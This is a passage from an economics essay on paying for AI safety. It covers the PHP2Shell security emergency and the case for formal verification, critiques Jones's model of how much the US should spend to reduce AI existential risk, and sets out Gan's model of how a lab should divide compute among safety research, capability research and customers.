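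The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the project had known of the first problem since 2024, when a developer noticed it while fixing something else. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking add-ons written by others. The security team decided by consensus and had few people who knew the code well enough, so work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

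AI-assisted research quickly changed this. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, and had a working attack by August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the fix took another ten weeks.

It isn't clear how much harm attackers did. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports exploitation but not on a mass scale. The two may measure different things, since many attempts can result in few successful break-ins. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

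Website owners had to pay for the emergency either way. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes one operator who had to secure more than 300 sites in 24 hours. If that took one person the whole 24 hours, each site took a little under five minutes, or about $4 at $50 an hour. For 10 million such sites, the bill would be about $40 million. At the price used above, a proof covering 50,000 lines of PHP would cost about $1.9 million over five years. If it would have prevented the emergency, it would be well worth the price for the owners as a group. But no single owner would pay more than $4, so nearly half a million of them would have to contribute.

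A large hosting company has a better reason to pay. If it ran a tenth of those sites, it would save $4 million and could fund the proof on its own. It might still wait for a rival to fund it, as companies may with safety research.

The people maintaining PHP gain even less from preventing such losses. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of unpaid volunteers and foundation-paid contractors. In September, the foundation temporarily hired one more developer, Daniel Scherzer, to help with a surge of reports from AI tools (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Six weeks later, Scherzer was publishing the emergency fixes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, while governments across Europe took servers offline, according to *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026).

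Outside funders do support this work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded the 2024 audit, and Alpha-Omega, which supports open-source security, pays for the team Scherzer joined. Calif's audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Some of the larger budgets are for finding and patching flaws with AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid $8.5 million in prizes at the 2025 final of a contest for systems that do this in open-source code. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, offered up to $100 million in model credits for securing important software and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. At $25 per line, $4 million would pay for verifying about 160,000 lines.

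Model credits help find flaws, but PHP was short of people who could decide what to do about them. Between July 1 and mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that one of them came from an incomplete fix in October. Proofs wouldn't have solved the shortage of people either, since the team already knew about the flaw it tried to fix in October, but they might have helped more with the fix.

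### Do cheap attacks make proofs worth buying?

Supporters of verification argue that agents should increase demand for it. Companies now ship far more code than people can read, and attackers can use agents to search all of it for mistakes. Attacks raise p, the chance of a serious failure in the buyer's calculation. If serious failures became ten times as likely, proving the rest of the bank's payment system would avoid $10 million of losses instead of $1 million, enough to justify the proof even at today's price. The whole booking application would still not be worth verifying, even if proofs were ten times cheaper.

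The objection is that testing and AI review are good enough for most buyers. Defenders can use agents just as attackers can, and a proof is worth only as much as the losses it prevents beyond what cheaper methods would. If AI review removes 90 percent of the loss that a proof of the bank's core payment code would prevent, the proof is worth $300,000 instead of $3 million. The bank shouldn't buy it at $750,000 but should at $75,000. So for code this valuable, the decision depends heavily on how much risk AI review leaves, which nobody has measured well.

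PHP provides evidence for both sides. An AI-assisted audit took less than two weeks to find an attack that people had missed for two years, so AI review clearly works. But months of auditing by several firms still missed critical flaws that were found in November, and review can't show that none remain. Bun is a good example for the reply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the new version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed a change, except that it starts faster on Linux.

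For most software, writing more code is probably a better use of agents than proving code correct, because the developer can usually ship a fix within days and the damage is small. Proofs are more worthwhile when a mistake is hard to undo, as when a smart contract sends money to a thief, or when one mistake exposes millions of users. The code must also change slowly enough that keeping the proofs up to date takes little work. Only a small part of the world's code meets these conditions, and much of that part is shared code that no single user has enough reason to pay to verify.

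### Proofs can also train stronger models

Another reason for AI companies to pay for proofs is that a proof checker is a very reliable grader for reinforcement learning. A model can't satisfy it by handling only a few test cases.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof using Lean to grade its proofs, and the system solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers could also train AI systems on proofs about software, which would teach skills that customers pay for.

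The value of proofs as training material could make AI companies some of the largest buyers of verification. Suppose proving an open-source library correct costs $750,000 and would save an AI company $300,000 in expected losses. That saving alone wouldn't justify the cost, but the company would pay if the proof and the specification were also worth $600,000 as training material. However, it might then choose libraries that make good training problems over those whose failure would hurt the most people.

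Funding verification can also advance AI capabilities. A model that gets better at proving programs correct will probably write better code, which speeds up capability research. How far the skill carries over to work without a formal specification is uncertain. A funder who wants safer software but not stronger models could forbid the company it pays from training on the results. That would do little for open-source code. Proofs about such code are most useful if everyone can check them, but if they are public, every other AI company could train on them.

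## How much would society want to spend on reducing AI risk?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the cost of reducing AI risk in the United States with the loss this would prevent, which is the death of everyone in the country. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds that in most cases Americans should spend at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, on reducing this risk every year for about a decade, even if they care only about their own lives.

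His basic point is more reliable than his percentages. The percentages depend on a guess about how much risk a dollar removes, and they seem to contain a unit error that makes spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is.

### The price of a 1 percent risk

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This figure adds up what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million and can expect to save one life.

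If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per head, which is about $85,000, but the money protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or about 6 to 12 percent of output per head. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so removing part of it is worth less.

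Jones also points to the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He grants that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent was the right amount.

Jones considers 1 percent a conservative figure for the risk from AI, because the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, quotes critics who think the survey's questions were slanted toward extinction.

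### Jones's model

People receive income y over a period of T years and divide it between consumption c and safety spending x. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, subject to c + x = y.

- u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
- δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, which falls as x rises.
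- V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive.
- β reduces that value a little because it lies in the future.

At the best x, the last dollar of safety spending costs as much satisfaction today as it adds by improving the odds of survival. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of future life divided by current consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Using values he considers low, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent.

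A fuller answer needs a rule for how risk responds to money. Jones assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction that money could ever remove, N is the number of people paying and α is how quickly their spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. A full year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove half of the removable part and so cut the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

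| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
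| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend on reducing AI risk always rises with the size of the risk and the value placed on life. It peaks at some intermediate level of effectiveness, because people should keep their money if spending it does very little, and a small amount is enough if it works extremely well.

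The best amount can also be zero. In Jones's model, this happens roughly when ξ × T × W is below 1, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of it, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 percent, and in either case people should spend nothing.

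Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the fraction of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP removed between 0 and 99 percent of that fraction. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the risk ranged up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the best share was zero in 13 percent of the runs.

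### A problem with the units

The baseline result is inconsistent with the initial arithmetic. Giving up 15.8 percent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs a person about $134,000. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000, which is less than the cost.

Jones seems to have measured income and spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in years, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, leaving 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a year's GDP would buy safety worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar would return only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend at baseline is zero.

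For a ten-year period, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's figure of 8.3 percent of GDP for a 0.5 percent risk therefore applies to a 5 percent risk, and his 15.8 percent applies to a 10 percent risk. The survey's medians still imply very large spending. But spending drops to zero in every case in the table that counts only people alive today, and it would also drop to zero in most of the simulations that produced the 8.1 percent average. The simple estimate falls from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year.

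### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The corrected baseline gives zero spending largely because Jones is so pessimistic about how much money can reduce the risk. Under his assumption, the first $310 billion removes less than 1 percent of the removable risk. The first few billion would probably do much more per dollar, because funders can start with the best projects.

The next table uses his model with consistent units. It varies the risk and the total spending needed to remove half of the removable risk, and keeps his other baseline values.

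| Risk without spending | One year's GDP ($31 trillion) | A tenth ($3.1 trillion) | A hundredth ($310 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

The best share of GDP to spend per year ranges from nothing to almost 16 percent, and no experiment has shown which column is right. Jones's simulations don't settle this, because they assume that every level of effectiveness is equally likely. His August 2025 slides still end with the question of which strategies would be effective.

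It is easier to say whether a little more spending would be worthwhile than how much to spend in total. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. An extra $1 billion therefore pays for itself if it removes more than 1/34,000 of a 1 percent risk that they all die. A good research programme should easily achieve this, though a bad one might not.

Spending more could also do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) points out that people working on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse. The commenter would be very concerned that spending $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off than spending nothing. If a quarter of the money raised the risk as much per dollar as the rest lowered it, half of the benefit would disappear.

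Good projects could also run out. One percent of GDP is more than all US private investment in AI in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. A government that tried to spend that much next year would probably bid up the pay of the same few thousand specialists. AI agents should ease the shortage of labour, but only for research they can do well.

Another reader of the post objects that some health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of $10 million. This matters to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), who wrote the post, replies that Jones is addressing policymakers in their usual terms, which cover American lives and roughly the next twenty years.

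### Counting other people

Because extinction would kill everyone, even a little altruism toward foreigners greatly raises the value a government would place on reducing the risk. There are about 23 people outside the United States for each American, so a government that valued a foreign life at just over 4 percent of an American one would count twice the benefit from the same reduction in risk as a government that valued only American lives.

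One extension of Jones's model estimates this concern for others from foreign aid budgets, which show that countries already give up some income to save strangers. Including this concern raises the simple estimate from 1.8 to about 4 percent of GDP. Both figures have the same problem with units, so the doubling is more informative than the levels. In the corrected baseline, doubling the benefit would raise the return on the first dollar from 42 to about 85 cents, which is still not quite enough to justify spending it.

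Jones instead adds one future generation, as large as today's population, and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises his baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP and the average of his simulations from 8.1 to 18.4 percent. With consistent units, the baseline including this generation is about 5 percent. So at a 1 percent risk and with Jones's pessimistic view of how much spending can reduce it, the case for spending depends on caring about people who aren't alive yet.

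Governments don't seem to spend this way. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at asteroid defence, which also protects everyone at once. She puts US spending on it at no more than about $3 billion and guesses that this halved the chance of a devastating impact. This implies that the US spends about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If taxpayers value protection from AI at the same rate, spending $1 billion is worthwhile only if it removes at least about 1/2,500 of a 1 percent risk.

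People may value their survival more than low spending implies. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and countries have a reason to let others pay. The United States and Europe fund nearly all asteroid defence, although an impact could happen anywhere. The temptation to rely on others is stronger with AI, because a country that slows its own AI development also gives up income, and its rivals may speed up.

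### What the world spends now

Impatient_Longtermist cites an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. That comparison is out of date, and the estimate looks far too low to include much of what AI companies spend.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives newer figures for philanthropy. Longview's total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of $354 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. These three add up to nearly half a billion dollars, though this sum may count some grants twice and leaves out other donors such as Coefficient Giving, which funds the safety group Redwood Research.

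Companies probably spend more. The earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety compute for the first half of 2026, $320 million to $390 million, implies $640 million to $780 million a year, excluding researchers' pay. If all five leading labs spent that much, their safety compute and the three funders' grants would total about $4 billion a year, or 0.013 percent of US GDP. One percent of GDP would be more than 70 times as much. The $4 billion is only a rough guess because four of the labs publish no comparable figure, but even five times that amount would be far below one percent of GDP.

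Jones says in Gilson (2026), a Stanford article, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This claim is safer than any particular percentage. Jones's August 2025 slides also give a more modest figure of a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Every nonzero cell in the corrected table is at least 0.2 percent.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies listing their shares, and Anthropic has since done so. But much of this money depends on AI companies succeeding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if those companies' valuations fell by 80 percent.

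### Why a share of GDP isn't a share of compute

Even if Americans decided to spend 1 percent of GDP on AI safety, that would not determine what share of its compute Anthropic should give to safety. Anthropic's compute bill is running at about $40 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of US GDP, so the national safety budget would be almost eight times the company's whole compute bill.

A large change in how one company divides its compute would also be small relative to GDP. If Anthropic raised safety from 6 to 20 percent of its R&D compute, the extra chips would cost roughly $3.4 billion to $4.1 billion a year, or just over 0.01 percent of GDP.

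The two shares also involve different sacrifices. In Jones's model, people fund safety by consuming less, and their spending doesn't change how fast AI develops. A company that puts more compute into safety has less for capability research or serving customers, which can change how soon dangerous models arrive. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, so decisions about the two are hard to separate.

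Much of a national budget for reducing AI risk would go to things other than chips, which could include vaccines against engineered viruses or government inspectors. Jones also asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. His work is relevant to how much society should give up in total. The split of compute within a company, which Gan treats as a separate problem, depends on how much another chip-hour would achieve in each use.

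### Could faster progress be safer?

Jones takes the speed of progress as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask in *Existential Risk and Growth* whether slowing it down would help, and find that faster progress often lowers the total risk.

"State risk" depends on the technology a society has. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage that carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, after which it is safe. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 33 percent. If humanity moves through it twice as fast, the stage lasts 10 years and the chance is about 18 percent. Stopping partway through would mean facing the 2 percent annual risk forever. If the risk never falls toward zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

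But why would the danger ever end? Their answer is that richer societies buy more safety. They write the yearly risk as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible output that people consume and δ̄ is a constant. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same fraction, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level instead, x halves and the risk falls by half. Since another dollar matters less to people who are already rich, they should eventually choose more safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

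This supports Jones's view that safety is worth more as people get richer and gives no reason to spend less on it, but it also depends on someone being able to respond in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) warns that this response may never come if people lock in the goals of a very powerful AI before they understand the danger.

Some risks come from the speed of change. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, faster progress only brings the same risks forward, but it raises the total risk if rushing makes each technology more dangerous. Suppose doubling the speed raises the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2 to 8 percent. Ten years at the faster speed then carry a 57 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 33 percent for the same progress over twenty years at the old speed. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that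 the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

The argument for speed applies most clearly when every technology advances together, which may not be true of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, so speeding up other technology makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. A reader's comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that unsafe AI gains more from extra computing power than safe AI does. If so, adding chips everywhere would worsen the imbalance. Faster progress is much easier to defend if agents speed up safety research at least as much as capability research.

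## Should extra safety compute come from customers or from capability research?

A company that wants to give safety research more chips has to take them from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers means slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices. Taking them from capability research delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

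Gan built an economic model in 2026 to work out which source could give up compute with the smaller loss. With the baseline numbers, the compute should come from customers if they could use most of the chips that become free once capability research ends. That answer could easily change, and the little evidence on how companies use compute and how much customers value it favors taking it from capability research instead. The finding that extra safety compute does the most good early is more robust.

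### A company with three uses for its chips

The model follows one company through the takeoff period. At every moment the company divides its compute so that

x + s + i = 1,

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. These are shares of all the company's compute. The total stock of compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, starts at 0 and reaches 1 at the end of the takeoff period. It grows at the rate

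Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute. With ε = 1/2, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which combines two kinds of risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous model is in use. Step risk comes from creating a stronger model and depends on how much capability rises, however long that takes. Slowing capability growth therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

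Slowing down can still help, because it gives the stock of safety knowledge, S, more time to grow before each stronger model arrives. The monthly rate of catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is state risk per month and k(F) is step risk per unit of capability gained. Each 0.69 added to S halves the danger. Adding up the monthly rates over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

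The baseline uses these numbers:

- **Shares.** Capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent.
- **Speed and danger.** As in Gan's racing model, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.
- **Safety research.** At the 5 percent share, a month of work removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since the company also learns by watching the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.
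- **Customers.** The value they get grows with the square root of their compute multiplied by model quality, and quality rises tenfold.
- **Deadline.** No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could take the lead.

The timing and risk figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulating AI companies. Gan assumed most of the other figures. The 8.3 percent is the value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

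### Moving five points of compute

If the company raises its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all compute, safety researchers learn about 21 percent faster, because ½ × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.21. This is true whether the extra compute comes from customers or from capability research.

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share drops from 45 to 40 percent. Throughout the takeoff period, they get √(40/45), or 94.3 percent, of the value they would have otherwise. Capability still advances on the same schedule.

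If capability research pays, its share drops from 50 to 45 percent, so at any given capability and date it runs at √0.9, or about 0.95, of its old speed. Finding the new finishing date takes one more step, because compute keeps growing. Research capacity doubles every year, so the capacity accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed the company needs 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 to finish. The slower company finishes when

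0.949 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83,

which gives t ≈ 18.6 months. With a constant stock of compute it would have taken 19 months. Growth makes up part of the delay, because the slower company reaches each later stage with more chips.

The extra 0.6 months also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. By the end of the takeoff period, the final model's state risk is about 27 percent lower than in the baseline if the extra safety compute comes from customers, and about 32 percent lower if it comes from capability research. Capability research is the better source on safety alone, but customers then wait longer for better models and for any chips that become available once capability research no longer needs them.

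### When customers are the cheaper source

How much customers lose from that wait depends on whether they can use the half of the company's chips that become free after the takeoff period, when capability research ends. If they can use all of them, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and they lose a lot with each week of delay. If the freed chips are poorly suited to serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45 percent and they lose only some model quality from the delay.

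Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, starting at a point where customers have already given up some compute and the split is 50 percent for capability research, 14.8 percent for safety and 35.2 percent for customers. The table shows the effect of giving safety another percentage point. It lists services lost as a percentage of all the services customers would have received over the takeoff period in the baseline.

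| | Customers pay | Research pays, customers can use all freed chips | Research pays, customers can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Hazard removed per 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

Customers are a better source of extra safety compute than capability research if they would get more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. At 63.5 percent the two sources are equally good, and below that capability research should also give up some compute.

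Customers could probably use most of the freed chips, given how scarce compute is now. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its leased or dedicated infrastructure may be poorly suited to its needs. If customers' use grew gradually over the 6 to 24 months after the takeoff period, the case for taking the extra safety compute from customers would be stronger, because each month of delay would postpone all of that growth.

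### What moves the 63.5 percent

The threshold moves a lot when Gan changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed responds less to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% |
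| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers' value grows with the fourth root of services | 239.9% |
| Customers' value grows with services to the power 0.75 | 42.9% |
| The takeoff period lasts 9 months | 60.6% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

When safety gets 5 percent of compute, customers can get at most 95 percent. If the threshold is higher than that, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

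The first four changes affect how long a cut to capability research delays everything else. When capability research already has most of the compute, or responds weakly to compute, losing a percentage point barely slows it down. Safety productivity matters because slower progress helps only if researchers learn something useful in the extra time. If safety productivity is below about 16 percent of the assumed value, taking compute from capability research reduces danger less than taking it from customers.

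The choice also depends on how much customers give up. The baseline threshold assumes that they lose 11.5 percent of their services over the takeoff period. The more they give up, the more they value each remaining chip. Once they give up about 30 percent, taking compute from capability research is the smaller sacrifice, however much they could use later.

### What the accounts of one company suggest

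Gan uses Anthropic's accounts to argue that extra safety compute should come from capability research. In the model, this holds regardless of what customers can use later if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute went to everything other than paying customers.

But not all of that 73 percent is capability research. If 73 percent is the exact figure, capability research falls below the 64 percent cutoff once safety research, free users and internal use together take more than 9 points. Safety research probably takes about 4 points, so free users and internal use would need to take only about 5 more. The 2025 figure, at least 62 percent, was already just below the cutoff. The accounts are consistent with Gan's conclusion but don't establish it.

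The same filing supports a second, more persuasive argument. Anthropic reports that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply and that its strategy puts frontier research first. It therefore seems to turn away paying customers to keep chips in research, so it apparently values an extra research chip more than the revenue that chip would earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which matters much less to society than to Anthropic. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would cut capability research before rationing customers any further.

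Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion. Gan cites estimates that when tokens get 1 percent more expensive, customers buy only slightly more than 1 percent fewer. The square root in the baseline implies a drop of 2 percent. If the estimates are right, each further cut in customers' compute hurts them much more than the baseline assumes, and the extra safety compute should come from capability research in every case. But the estimates are short-run, and customers would probably respond more strongly if they had time to switch to other tools.

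### Why early spending wins

At the baseline sacrifice, when the company uses the extra safety compute matters more than where it comes from. Customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over the takeoff period, roughly two average months' worth, which is enough to give safety research a constant 14.8 percent of compute. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of that compute early lowers the chance to 51 percent, with the same total loss of services and no delay to any capability. Letting the company cut capability research as well lowers it by at most another 0.9 percentage points.

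In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute. Its share then falls in steps and returns to 5 percent around month 15, when capability is halfway to its endpoint. A simpler schedule does almost as well. If safety gets about 26 percent of compute for the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, the chance of catastrophe is 52 percent.

Adding safety compute early works better than adding it late, partly because knowledge gained in the first month protects every later model, while knowledge gained in the last month protects almost nothing. Over the takeoff period, compute grows eightfold and model quality tenfold, so the value customers get from a fixed share of compute rises about ninefold (√80 ≈ 8.9). Customers therefore also lose only about a ninth as much value if a percentage point of compute is taken from them at the start instead of at the end.

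Three assumptions help produce this result:

- A lost unit of service counts the same whenever customers lose it, apart from a small discount for time. Growth models such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's drop this assumption, and safety spending then tends to rise over time.
- The danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continued, late safety research would also have something to protect.
- Safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the number of chips. A 10 percent share teaches researchers as much in month 1 as in month 18, when it contains eight times as many chips.

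The third assumption is hard to reconcile with a world where chips run AI agents that do research. If safety output grew with the square root of the chips used, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to spend early, though the other two reasons would remain.

Better models might also make safety research more productive, as Amodei argues they already have. In the baseline, shifting safety's share toward the end of the takeoff period could make sense only if productivity rose more than 3.2-fold over that period. Gan's paper on risk ceilings and development deadlines tests a related choice, when to begin a 12-month pause in which capability research's chips go to safety. If safety productivity stays constant, starting at once is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. Starting at once is also best if productivity triples, unless half of the early knowledge becomes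 useless for later models. In that case the best start is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points more than starting at once, which lowers it by 45.

### Larger sacrifices

The source of the compute matters much more when society is willing to give up more services. The table shows the lowest chance of catastrophe Gan found in each case, with shares that can change up to eleven times:

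| Services customers give up over the takeoff period | Only customers pay | Research can also pay, all freed chips usable | Research can also pay, no freed chips usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The cuts to capability research come mostly at the start. An early cut delays every later model, so knowledge has longer to build up before each one arrives. It also means the company spends the extra months with its least dangerous models.

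Where the extra safety compute comes from could also matter at the smaller sacrifice if the baseline's assumptions about companies or customers are wrong. When customers can't use the freed chips, cutting capability research as well gains 0.9 points in the baseline. It gains 8.5 points if capability research starts with 65 percent of compute, and 13 points if the value customers get grows with the fourth root of services.

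### How much depends on the assumed risks

All these probabilities depend on the assumed 75 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 percent, front-loaded safety spending lowers it to 14 percent. A 10 percent chance, close to the upper median in the survey of AI researchers that Jones used, falls to 5.3 percent. In each case, front-loaded spending removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard.

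That 49 percent also depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, in which case the best front-loaded schedule would leave a 51 percent chance. If the pause would cut it only to 50 percent, the schedule would leave 58 percent. If the pause would cut it to 30 percent, the schedule would leave 43 percent. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the evidence doesn't rule out any of these numbers, or much worse ones.

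The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research depends less on these judgements. Changing the chance of catastrophe at full speed doesn't move the 63.5 percent threshold, because it scales the benefit from both sources equally. Changing when the danger arises, or how it divides between state and step risk, moves the threshold by less than 2 percentage points.

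### Committing before anyone knows whether safety research works

Gan also asks which constant shares of compute a regulator should set if it must choose before learning how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities. If customers could use all the freed chips, the best fixed rule at the baseline sacrifice gives safety 14.5 percent of compute and leaves capability research at 50 percent.

In the ten possibilities without capability spillovers, a regulator who knew which one was true would have chosen the same shares as the rule from the options tested. But if safety research were a quarter as productive as assumed, and models just as dangerous, the rule would only reduce the chance of catastrophe from 98 percent at full speed to 97 percent.

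Spillovers from safety research to capability change the best choice more. Suppose each chip used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. Under the same rule, the takeoff period then ends about a week early, and customers get better models sooner. Customers lose less than the regulator expected, so it could have moved more compute to safety research. Not doing so leaves the risk up to 5.9 points higher than necessary. The regulator would therefore benefit from knowing in advance which safety projects also make models stronger.

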